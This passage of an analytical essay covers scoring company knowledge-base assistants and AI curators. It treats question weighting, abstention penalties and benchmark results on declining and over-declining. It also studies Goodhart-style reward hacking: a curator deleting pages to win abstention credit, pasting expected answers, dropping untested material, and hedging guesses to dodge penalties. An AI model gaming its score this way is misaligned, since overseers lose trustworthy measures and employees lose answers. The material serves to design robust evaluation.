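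That seems reasonable for most of a wiki, but weak for emergencies. The Consortium relies on each user of an article to check and correct it. Few people will have checked the breach guide before someone needs it urgently, and that person will have trouble noticing a mistake. A minimum standard protects such pages better. It can also protect small groups if the company reports their results separately. A later section discusses questions with no recorded frequency, which are a harder case.

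Estimates of value also encourage lobbying. The finance team could move its guide to the top of the list by claiming that an expense answer is worth $112 instead of $10. Hospitals have the same incentive, since *The problem with composite indicators* warns that different weights might give a hospital almost any rank. *Measurement matters* reports that changes to a US penalty scheme cost hospitals millions. It also lists the weights in successive versions of PSI 90, where accidental punctures fell from 38% of the weight to less than 1% in a single revision.

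A company can limit lobbying by having someone who doesn't own any of the pages set the values before anyone sees the scores, and by requiring evidence such as ticket times. A team could also inflate the frequency of its own questions by asking them repeatedly. Counting each person once per topic each month would make that harder, and would stop someone who rephrases a failed question four times from counting as four people.

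A question may also be popular because the documents are bad. Suppose the new password guide is so clear that 400 of the 500 people who used to ask now find the answer themselves, and the assistant answers 90% of the remaining 100 questions correctly. Its wrong answers fall from about 369 a month to 229, yet its score weighted by current traffic falls from 63.2% to 61.9%, because the questions that remain across all topics are harder on average. If the company keeps the old weights while it compares the two versions, the score rises to 73.2%. It should therefore keep the weights fixed during a comparison and also report the number of failures. For some topics, the best repair is to change the product or policy instead of the documents. *Demand Driven* suggests using patterns in demand to find products and policies that need fixing. For example, a simpler login page might prevent most password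 questions.

### Settling the choice

The company should first check whether the choice of weights matters by ranking the possible edits under each set that someone seriously defends. If the same guide comes first every time, the curator can start on it.

If not, the company could run a trial with two similar groups of offices, giving each group its own copy of the knowledge base and the same number of curator hours. One group's curators would weight questions by frequency and the other's by frequency × value, with the same minimum standard for breaches in both. After six months, the company would compare what each group spent on handling questions, escalating them and correcting mistakes. If the value weights led to lower costs, the estimates behind them were probably good enough to use.

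A trial like this can't test the $20,000 estimate. With five breach questions a month, a 20% failure rate and a one in 100 chance that a failure leads to a serious loss, the company would expect only one serious loss every 100 months. It can stage a breach and measure how quickly staff report it, but managers still have to decide how much to spend to prevent a loss that may never happen. They make that decision explicit when they set a minimum standard, but it can go unnoticed when a dollar estimate is built into the score.

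## How should an assistant be scored when it declines to answer?

The downstream score needs a number for every reply, including "I couldn't find anything about that." When an employee of the toy company asks about gym memberships, this reply is honest but doesn't answer the question. If the company counts it as a failure, an assistant that makes up an answer scores no worse, but counting it as a success gives a curator no reason to write the missing page.

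### Four situations

What the documents contain and what people in the organisation know can differ, and the right response depends on both.

| Situation | Example | What a good reader does | What the curator should get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documented and found | How do I replace a laptop? | Answers from the guide | Credit |
| Documented but missed | "My screen went black, who can help?", when the search doesn't return the laptop guide | Searches again in other words, then admits it found nothing and suggests the IT desk | A charge, because a better title might fix it |
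| Known but undocumented | Can I expense a gym membership? | Replies that it found nothing and suggests asking HR | A charge until someone adds the page |
| Known to nobody | What will next year's hotel limit be, before the finance team has set it? | Replies that it found no answer | Nothing, unless a page misled the reader into inventing one |

When a search returns nothing useful, the assistant can't tell whether the answer is on a badly titled page, known only to someone in HR, or nonexistent. It should therefore get the same score for declining in all three cases. The curator's score should differ between them, because a curator can retitle a page or ask HR but can't find an answer that doesn't exist, such as a limit nobody has set.

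Someone has to label the test questions by asking the people who would know. In Warsaw, about half of the students' questions had no matching page, and such labels would have distinguished the questions that a new page could answer from those that no page could. A question about a colleague's salary has a known answer, but the assistant shouldn't give it, so declining that question shouldn't count against the curator either.

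A curator can sometimes help even when nobody knows the answer. If the curator has noted that finance will set the hotel limit in November, the assistant can pass that on, which is more useful than replying that it found nothing.

### When it pays to answer

A simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −c for a wrong answer. If the reader's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

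p − c(1 − p).

This is above 0, the score for declining, only when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points (c = 3), a reader gains by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. At 80%, answering gains 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 3 × 0.2), and at 60% it loses 0.6. The threshold is 50% with c = 1 and 90% with c = 9.

Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring sets c to 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a major reason language models keep making things up. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

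Kalai and colleagues describe two models that are identical except that one declines when unsure and the other always guesses. Suppose both can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing, and guessing gets 10 of the other 40 right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the guesser wins by 70 points to 60. If three points are deducted for each wrong answer (c = 3), the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and scores −20. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for made-up answers would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

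Right-or-wrong scoring can also reward a curator for deleting text that keeps the assistant from guessing. Suppose the travel policy includes the line "Limits differ by city, so check with your manager", and the assistant therefore declines to name a figure. If the assistant would guess without that line, and its guesses are sometimes right, deleting the line raises the score.

The threshold is only useful if the reader's confidence is realistic. In *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of replies, although their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A reader that is always certain will always answer, whatever the penalty. A company should therefore check a reader's stated confidence against its results on held-out questions before relying on that confidence.

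*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from MIT, trains models to give a confidence with each answer and adds a Brier score to the reward for being correct. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. This encourages realistic confidence without requiring a choice of c. But it doesn't encourage declining, since a reader that reports its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, which is never below zero. The company still has to decide how much confidence an answer needs before employees see it.

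### How well older models declined

*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a tool that writes six kinds of unanswerable request for any collection of documents. For most kinds, a language model picks a passage, writes a related request, and explains why nobody could fulfil that request. For questions outside the documents, the tool looks up recent news on topics from the collection, writes questions about it, and checks that the passages retrieved for each question don't contain the answer.

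The table gives the share of requests that two models handled acceptably, using documents from the TriviaQA question set. Which responses are acceptable depends on the kind of request. For example, a model may ask for clarification when a request is underspecified.

| Kind of request | Example | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no place given | 17% | 30% |
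| False assumption | When did the Disney resort in Georgia open? (there isn't one) | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46% | 79% |
| Wrong medium | Asking a text-only assistant for a photo | 32% | 88% |
| Unsafe | Asking for help with something harmful | 58% | 76% |
| Outside the documents | A related question that the documents don't answer | 81% | 95% |

Only the last kind directly concerns missing documents. A curator can do little about nonsense or requests for photos, so those questions belong in a test of the reader.

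Both models also answered about 85% of the answerable TriviaQA questions correctly, so Claude's better handling of unanswerable requests did not come with lower accuracy there. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Claude handled 88% of unanswerable requests acceptably, compared with 60% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 30% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 37% for GPT-4o.

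Peng and colleagues also compared three prompts.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: acceptable | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| Second prompt | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Third prompt | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

The second prompt was clearly worth using on TriviaQA. The third made the model decline so often on MuSiQue that it lost two thirds of its correct answers. Peng and colleagues calculate a joint score that gives a weight of 0.7 to correct answers and 0.3 to acceptable handling of unanswerable requests, and they advise each company to choose its own weights. On TriviaQA, the default and third prompts have almost the same joint score (77.6 and 77.3) but produce very different assistants, so a company should look at both measures separately before combining them.

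*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failures of the documents from failures of the model. Retrieved text counts as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency without seeing the right answers and matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples.

The models that Joren and colleagues tested declined less often when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. When the text was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But they were right 35% to 62% of the time, partly from memory and partly by luck on yes-or-no questions. An assistant that declined whenever the text was insufficient would lose those right answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the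 model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone.

The sufficiency label could help a curator find gaps, but it shouldn't be the curator's target. The old travel policy counts as sufficient for the hotel question under this definition because it supports a plausible answer, $150.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave definite final answers. A prompt that listed situations in which to decline helped both kinds of model. Most of the questions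 came without company documents, so the results reflect the models themselves more than how they use a knowledge base.

RefusalBench tests the use of documents more directly. Muhamed and colleagues started with questions that the leading models had answered correctly and damaged the question or its source text in one of 176 ways, such as removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. Some changes were so slight that a good model should still answer. For the rest, the model had to decline and identify the type of problem. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did this 73.0% of the time with a single document. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. These figures understate how often models declined, since declining for the wrong reason counted as a failure.

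### Results published in 2026

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started with 491 real queries from Chinese company systems in fields such as energy, medicine and law. In 227 of its test cases, the documents were on the right topic but lacked the information needed. The table shows, for some of the 13 models, the share of these cases in which each model identified the gap and declined to answer.

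| Model | Declined correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.6% |

These results are much worse than the 81% and 95% that older models achieved on out-of-document questions in the UAEval4RAG test. The difference probably comes from the test cases rather than the models, because every case here included closely related documents, which make a wrong answer easier to believe. Company wikis often contain such documents. For example, a page on expenses might cover hotels and flights but not gyms.

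Some cases included explicit instructions on handling evidence, such as to report missing information. Only two of the 13 models declined significantly more often in those cases. Miao and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Reasoning seemed to help, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking declined correctly 18.1 points more often than the standard version. This finding conflicts with the AbstentionBench result, and the effect of reasoning probably depends on how developers train the model and whether it has documents to check.

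Only 12 of the 227 gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the rest. They checked that constructed contradictions were about as hard as natural ones but did not report the same check for gaps. *EARS* (2026) cautions that artificially altered questions in abstention tests generally may not reflect what people really ask. The newest model in the table dates from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

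### Declining too often

A model can do well on unanswerable questions by declining almost everything. In the single-document part of RefusalBench, GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have declined but declined more than 60% of those it should have answered.

Irrelevant documents can also make a model decline questions it could answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on questions it could answer from memory. It declined none of them when it had no documents, but 35.5% when it had ten irrelevant ones. When one of the ten documents was useful, it again declined none. Joren and colleagues found instead that documents made models less likely to decline, but they tested larger models, and their documents often contained part of the answer.

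Commercial products also decline too often. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that in one third of a vendor product's failures in pilot runs, the product declined even though the retrieved text contained the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the same problem in both large and small models, including a rate of 12% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. A curator can't fix these failures by adding documents, and shouldn't lose points for them if the same reader also declines with the gold documents in its prompt.

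Training a model to decline doesn't necessarily teach it which questions to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models trained for this purpose and found that they abstained better but answered fewer of the answerable questions, a trade-off no better than other models offered. One of them declined 395 answerable questions. Other systems got 65.7% of those right, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions, so the model was not mainly declining the hard ones.

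The reward used in training has a large effect on when a model declines. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model with a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. With a penalty of 1 point for declining an answerable question, the model declined 20.4% of answerable questions and answered 57.2% correctly. Without the penalty, it declined 36.2% and answered 46.1% correctly, but it also declined more of the unanswerable questions (82.4% compared with 68.1%).

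The reward for naming what is missing would suit a company assistant well. If the assistant says, "I found the expenses policy, but it doesn't mention gym memberships," the employee has a reason to ask HR and the curator has a possible gap to look into.

### The deletion exploit

In most tests of abstention, a question counts as unanswerable if the documents supplied with it don't contain the answer. This is reasonable for comparing readers, because every reader gets the same documents. But a curator can change the documents, and therefore which questions count as unanswerable.

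Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 20 wrong because the pages it relies on are out of date. The company gives a full point for declining a question that the documents don't support. If the curator deletes those pages, the assistant declines all 20 questions and its score becomes perfect. Employees are better off without the wrong answers, but their 20 questions are still unanswered. Deleting the whole wiki would also produce a perfect score, because the assistant would decline every question.

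There are three main remedies:

- **Fixed labels.** The company labels each question according to what the organisation knows, and the labels don't change when the curator edits the documents.
- **Less credit for declining.** Even a justified refusal earns less than a right answer.
- **A charge for known gaps.** The curator loses points when the assistant declines a question that someone in the organisation can answer.

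The table gives the average score per question under several rules, with −3 for a wrong answer. It assumes that the organisation knows the answers to all 100 questions and that the reader always declines when it has no relevant page.

| Rule | No edit | Outdated pages deleted | Outdated pages corrected | Everything deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels follow the documents, 1 for declining | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
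| Labels follow the documents, 0.3 for declining | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Fixed labels, 0 for declining | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed labels, −1 for a known gap | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Giving less credit for declining is enough to make correction the best edit here. But if the labels change with the documents, deleting everything still scores better than leaving the wiki alone. Fixed labels prevent that, so a company should probably start with them, even though they require more work from experts.

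Deletion can still be tempting with fixed labels. Suppose the reader gives a right answer to a share p of the questions that depend on a page. Keeping the page earns p − c(1 − p) per question, and deleting it earns −g, where g is the charge for a known gap. Deletion pays if

p < (c − g) / (1 + c).

With c = 3 and no charge for declining, the curator gains by deleting any page that leads to right answers less than 75% of the time. A page that works 70% of the time is probably worth repairing, but deleting it takes a second and repairing it might take an hour. A charge of 1 lowers the threshold to 50%. A charge of 3 lowers it to zero, which is too low because the curator would gain nothing by removing a page that always misleads people.

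The argument for an extra penalty is weaker than the argument for fixed labels. If an employee has to ask HR, the score already reflects that, because the assistant doesn't earn the point for a right answer. The best reason to add a penalty is that a deleted page may also contain facts that no test question covers. A company that requires human approval for deletions might not need the penalty.

If the company does penalize declining, it should deduct the points from the curator's score, not the reader's, because a reader that lost a point for declining would guess more often. The penalty should also cover answers that are documented but that the reader misses. Otherwise, the curator could avoid it by giving a troublesome page a title that nobody would search for.

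As with the list of correct facts, someone other than the curator should own the labels and decide when to retire a question.

### Documents that state their own scope

An assistant could decline more reliably if it knew what the collection was supposed to cover. Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, points out that an agent using an ordinary search tool can't easily tell whether the knowledge is missing or the query was badly worded. Wu proposes putting a short guide at the top of the knowledge base to explain which topics the collection covers and excludes, where to look first, and when to stop searching. In this design, each folder has an index with a one-sentence description of every document. The documents list their sources, who checked them, and the date after which they may be outdated.

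At the toy company, the guide might list travel and equipment as the topics the collection covers, and HR as the contact for questions about benefits. The assistant could then send the gym question to HR without searching ten times. If someone asked about replacing a mouse, another search might be worthwhile because the guide lists equipment.

Wu tested the design on the 200 expert-written questions from Wix's help centre. It scored 0.889 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.767 reported for a similar system, Corpus2Skill. Wu calls this directional evidence because the two tests used different models and prompts. The result also doesn't show whether scope statements help an assistant decline, since the Wix experts wrote every answer from existing articles. A better test would remove some articles, add questions that no article ever covered, and compare the same agent with and without the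 guide.

A curator can also use a scope statement to cheat. If the curator adds "This collection does not cover flights", the assistant will decline every flight question, and a poorly designed scoring rule will count those refusals as correct. Someone with no stake in the score should approve the scope.

### Hedged and partial answers

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers, and the assistant replies, "Probably 12 weeks, but I couldn't confirm this." The right answer is 16. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so the assistant probably wouldn't be penalized for this one, even though the employee might still plan around 12 weeks. If the company scored replies this way, an assistant could avoid all penalties by adding "please check with HR" to every guess.

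Ignoring the caveat would also be unfair, because a caveat may prompt the employee to check the answer. The company could measure how often employees do this. If half of them check, the assistant might lose 1.5 points for a wrong hedged answer instead of 3. A right hedged answer should also earn less than a full point, since some people will spend time confirming it. Until the company has such data, it seems safest to treat any reply that gives a specific figure or instruction as an answer.

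Partial answers are easier to score if experts list the facts that a complete answer needs. Suppose an employee asks how to book a flight and how much baggage the company pays for. With a penalty of c = 3 for each wrong fact, an assistant that gets the booking right and says it found nothing about baggage scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which rewards it for giving the part it knows. If it invents a baggage rule, it scores (1 − 3) / 2 = −1.

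People should check a sample of the grades given to replies that decline to answer. The judge model in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but the one that graded answers about Korean policy reports was much worse at recognising refusals.

### Finding the right penalty

The penalty should reflect what wrong answers cost the company. Compared with declining, a right answer saves an amount B and a wrong one adds a cost H, so

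c = H / B.

In the earlier helpdesk example, a right answer about leave saved $30, and a wrong one cost an extra $30 on average because one employee in 20 acted on it. The penalty c is then 1, and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If employees came to trust the assistant and one in four acted on its mistakes, the extra cost would average $150, which would raise the penalty to 5 and the threshold to 83%. A company may therefore need to raise the penalty as its assistant gets better and people stop checking its answers.

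A trial could test these estimates. After checking that the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right, the company would randomly assign employees to versions that answer only when they are at least 50%, 75% or 90% sure. All versions would use the same documents. Over several months, the company would add up the cost of the time HR spent on questions and the cost of correcting mistakes. It would also survey people who had stopped using the assistant, since both wrong answers and constant refusals can drive them away. If the 75% version had the lowest total cost, that would support a penalty of about 3.

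For rare disasters such as a data breach, managers would again have to decide for themselves, and would probably choose a much higher penalty.

The penalty for known gaps is meant to influence the curator, so testing it needs a different experiment. Researchers could give the same AI curator several copies of one wiki and set the penalty to 0, 1 or 2 for each copy. People would then count the correct facts it deleted and the misleading pages it left in each copy. If the curator deleted few correct facts even with no penalty, fixed labels would be enough protection.

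## What a curator learns when it is trained on a fixed question set

When a curator edits the documents after every question and the questions stay the same, its score rises partly because the documents get better and partly because they come to fit those questions. Fair rules for scoring refusals don't prevent this. At the toy company, a curator that has seen the question "How do I replace a laptop?" could add a page with that exact title and one line, "Order one in the IT portal." The assistant would find the page every time and pass. An employee who has lost a laptop might get the same line instead of the full guide's instruction to phone the IT desk.

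### Ways to raise the score without helping anyone

The Goodhart effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and a curator can run into all of them.

Copying the test's wording is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which choosing whatever scores best also selects for luck. Suppose a curator tries 20 titles for a timetable page and keeps the one with the highest score. Some of that title's advantage comes from words that students generally use, and some from quirks of the test questions. The measured gain M is then the true gain G plus noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the true gain to expect from a measured gain is

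E[G | M] = M × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_noise²),

where σ_G and σ_noise are the standard deviations of the true gains and the noise. If these are 2 and 4 points, an edit that seems to gain 10 points has really gained about 2. It is still worth keeping, but the score exaggerates its value.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal moved together. One more page about passwords may help staff, but fifty more could fill the search results for any question that mentions an account and push down the page on closing a supplier's account. The score will still keep rising if the test has many password questions and none about suppliers.

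Pasting in answers is a *causal* failure. Explaining something well usually raises both the score and the page's usefulness to staff, but pasting in the expected answer raises the score directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing grades, which doesn't help anyone learn.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, a measure fails because another agent pursues its own goals. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras because officials paid for dead ones. A company that rewards its curator only for test results gives it a reason to drop untested material. If no question covers flights, deleting the flight instructions doesn't lower the curator's score and leaves fewer irrelevant passages for the search to return. Deleting pages to earn credit for abstention exploits the reward in a similar way.

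These categories overlap, since a curator that pastes in answers to earn a reward is also an agent with its own goal, but they are still useful because they call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to beat, because a correction like the one above accounts for the luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes beyond familiar cases.

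El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. For a curator, the question is whether training on some questions leaves the answers to other questions unchanged or makes them worse.

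### Pan and Yu's experiment

Pan and Yu tested this directly. They generated a fictional population of 500 people and described it in 5,864 one-sentence documents, such as one giving a person's job. None of the documents linked to any other. The curator, an agent running on gpt-5-mini, then worked through training questions one at a time:

1. It searches and reads the documents, using at most 15 actions, and gives one answer.
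2. It sees the correct answer and its own score.
3. It has up to 30 actions to add, edit, delete and link documents.

The curator's instructions are to identify the *keys* in the question, meaning the people, places, jobs, hobbies and relations it names, and to make sure each key has a complete index page. They don't specify which document was at fault. The curator went through 100 questions twice, which took about seven hours and cost about $13.

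A separate reader then used the finished collection to answer questions. It had the same model and search tools as the curator and also had 15 actions, but it had no editing tools and never saw the correct answers. Pan and Yu compared its results with those from the original collection on four groups of 34 questions. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

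| What the training had covered | F1 before | F1 after | Change in actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question itself | 0.618 | 0.912 | −25% |
| Both of its keys, but not the question | 0.765 | 0.941 | −12% |
| One of its keys | 0.647 | 0.706 | −2% |
| Neither key | 0.794 | 0.765 | +2% |

The improvement on new questions with both keys covered shows that the curator did more than memorise answers. On questions with neither key covered, the score fell by 0.029, equivalent to one question out of 34, so this group shows no clear harm. The change in the number of actions was statistically significant only for the trained questions.

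Most of the benefit came on questions that the reader previously couldn't finish within 15 actions. F1 on those questions rose from 0.12 to 0.88 when training had covered both keys, but only to 0.25 when it had covered neither. After the curator's training, the reader needed 8% to 20% more actions on untrained questions it could already finish, because the new index pages took up places in the search results.

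Pan and Yu repeated the experiment with PhantomWiki, which other researchers had built to generate fictional people and questions. F1 rose from 0.728 to 0.880 on the trained questions but fell from 0.765 to 0.718 on questions whose keys the training had not covered. Pan and Yu attribute the fall to index pages for other keys crowding the search results. The fall could also be chance, but extremal Goodhart would predict it.

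Even if these losses are real, they are small compared with the gains. Suppose every new question shares either both keys with the training questions or neither. With the changes in the table, the trained collection does better overall if more than about one new question in seven shares both (0.029 / (0.176 + 0.029) = 14%). Most companies would probably exceed that share, because their staff tend to ask about the same things repeatedly.

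The experiment has important limits. Pan and Yu ran it once on each set of documents and used the same model for the curator and the reader. The facts are invented, written from fixed templates, and never go out of date. The curator made 307 additions and only 12 deletions, so the results provide almost no evidence about the risk of dropping untested material.

### Storing an answer or building an index

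Suppose a training question is how many residents of Dorringham, one of the fictional cities, have astronomy as a hobby. After seeing the correct answer, the curator could add a document containing it, but that would help only with this question. It could instead build two index pages, one linking to every resident of Dorringham and the other to everyone whose hobby is astronomy. The reader can then compare the two lists and reuse each for other questions.

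The curator built indexes for roughly 8 cities and 54 hobbies and jobs, enough to support about 432 questions that combine a city with a hobby or job. Storing the answers instead would take a separate document for each question. Indexes also shorten searches. Finding all the residents of a city with 29 people takes six actions without an index and one with it. But an incomplete index can be worse than none, because the reader stops searching once it finds the index and may then confidently count nine people when there are fourteen.

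In an earlier version of the experiment, 80% of the documents the curator wrote only stated an answer. Pan and Yu then changed the instructions to explain that an index points to its members and doesn't list them in its text. In the main run, 242 of the 287 new documents (84%) were real indexes, 43 were empty pages that the curator never filled, and two stated an answer. In the indexes that Pan and Yu could check against the true facts, 94% of the links were correct, and 91% of the members that should have been included were.

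This suggests that instructions strongly influence whether a curator learns the test or the subject. The evidence is not conclusive, because the environment also changed between versions and Pan and Yu don't report how the reader performed with the answer-filled collection. Another precaution is to withhold the answers from the model that writes the entries, as WriteBack-RAG does.

Good instructions also seem to help control the collection's size. In a preliminary run without a rule against needless additions, the curator expanded an already organised collection to five times its size. Every edit looked constructive, but the reader's F1 fell by 17 points out of 100. Adding summaries of related documents, an approach based on GraphRAG, also lowered F1 by about 9 points on two of the four question groups.

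Pan and Yu warn that an evaluation based only on downstream scores can miss this kind of gradual damage. Their examples support a narrower claim, because they found both losses by testing the reader. Reviewing edits one at a time would have missed the first loss, and testing only the questions used in training would have missed most of the second. A company still has to inspect the documents to find damage to facts that no test question needs.

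### Rewarding what each entry adds

A curator can also waste effort learning the same lesson many times. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* using Knowledge Weaver, a method for training a small language model as a curator. The model reads records of four past tasks and writes one piece of advice of at most 100 words. The finished collection has 50 entries. Before each new task, an agent receives the ten entries that best match it.

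The simplest reward is the agent's success rate when it has only the new entry, so a second copy of a good tip gets as much reward as the first. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its shopping tasks without advice and 40% with a tip about checking the colour. It would also complete 40% with only a reworded version of that tip. With only a tip about choosing search terms, it completes 36%, but with both that tip and the colour tip, it completes 46%. The reworded tip gets a higher reward than the search tip, even though adding it to the original colour tip would leave the success rate at 40%.

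Zhao and colleagues therefore also rewarded each entry's *added value*, V(K′) − V(K), where K is the existing collection and K′ is the collection with the entry added. They gave this the same weight as the entry's success on its own.

They also used a signal that doesn't depend on task success. It compares how likely the curator was to write each word of an entry after reading its own four records with how likely it would have been after reading other records. Words that would be equally likely either way, such as those in generic advice, score low.

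The table shows the agent's success rates in percent on new tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Advice the agent received | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| From the untrained curator | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Trained on each entry's own success | 37.1 | 23.3 |
| The same, plus the information signal | 46.0 | 40.7 |
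| The same, plus the reward for added value | 54.0 | 42.0 |

The curator trained only on each entry's own success wrote redundant advice. In one of its WebShop collections, 48 of the 50 entries began with "Before", and the examples Zhao and colleagues print are all instructions to check the colour before buying. The agent did better with this curator's advice than with the untrained curator's, but better still with no advice.

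The added-value reward added 8.0 points on ALFWorld, which is good evidence that it can help. On WebShop it added only 1.3 points, less than the typical variation between runs, and the information signal produced nearly all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the added-value reward without the information signal, so its effect alone is unclear.

A wiki curator could use the same reward by testing a new page alongside the existing ones. That would discourage duplicate pages but not pages with pasted answers, because the first page to contain an answer raises the score on that question a lot.

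### Skills tuned on one set of tasks and tried on another

Studies of written skills, the task instructions described earlier, show more broadly how well such gains carry over. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compares six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks, using the same model throughout. Five methods repeatedly rewrite a skill after practice on training tasks, and the sixth writes it once. The paper defines *retention* as the gain on new tasks minus the gain on training tasks, with both gains measured against an agent with no skill.

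Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 raised the score on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 made the agent score lower on new tasks than it did with no skill. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task could move a score by up to 5.9 points. Some of the loss is also just regressional Goodhart. A skill that keeps half of its gain is still useful.

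Two edits from the same training run show why the training score is a poor guide to single edits.

| Edit to the skill | Training tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added general checks of the output files and their size | +2.5 | +10.0 |
| Changed "create summary files when required" to "always" | +5.0 | −5.0 |

The edit that looked better in training did harm because it turned a rule for some tasks into a rule for all of them. Reading the edits didn't help much either. A judge model predicted that both edits would be harmful, and across 45 edits its predictions were weakly related to the results on one benchmark and unrelated on another. It was much better at comparing finished skills, agreeing with the test results for 108 of 126 pairs. A judge model's opinion might therefore help someone choose between two finished versions of a guide, but a curator needs to test each edit by running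 it.

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits in business tasks. Each of their 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks that combine the same hidden company rules in new ways. Skills learned from the training tasks raised average test scores by 2.6 to 16.4 points, depending on the model and the feedback it received. These gains partly reflect how the benchmark was made, because the researchers kept only groups in which a trial agent had improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after learning from correct answers.

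When an agent took a skill from one business area to another, skills learned from correct answers lowered the score in five of six tests, by up to 5.0 points. Skills learned only from the scores of the agent's own attempts raised it in three and never lowered it by more than 1.0. Within the same area, however, learning from correct answers worked better for every model. A company might reasonably accept that trade-off for a page that the assistant retrieves only for one department's questions, but not for general instructions that it reads every time.

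The clearest case of harmful overfitting in the study comes from court administration. With a skill learned from correct answers, the agent scored 73.9% when it repeated the training cases but only 39.8% on new ones, compared with 48.4% without the skill. The skill's rules fit the training cases but left out when they applied. In one new case, the court had postponed the matter, so treating it as final would make the fee, the system entry and the document all wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking that each rule states what evidence triggers it, which outputs it changes and when it stops applying.

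*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents lost 4.8 to 7.5 points when they used skills developed for one professional role in another. Skills based on the work of several different models reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on a single model's work, which suggests that variety in the training material helps.

### Cases of good transfer

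Several studies found that knowledge learned from a few tasks helped with many new ones. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. The improvement appeared only where the new tasks still produced the kind of failure the lessons addressed. The only collection of lessons that brought no improvement was never used on the unseen tasks.

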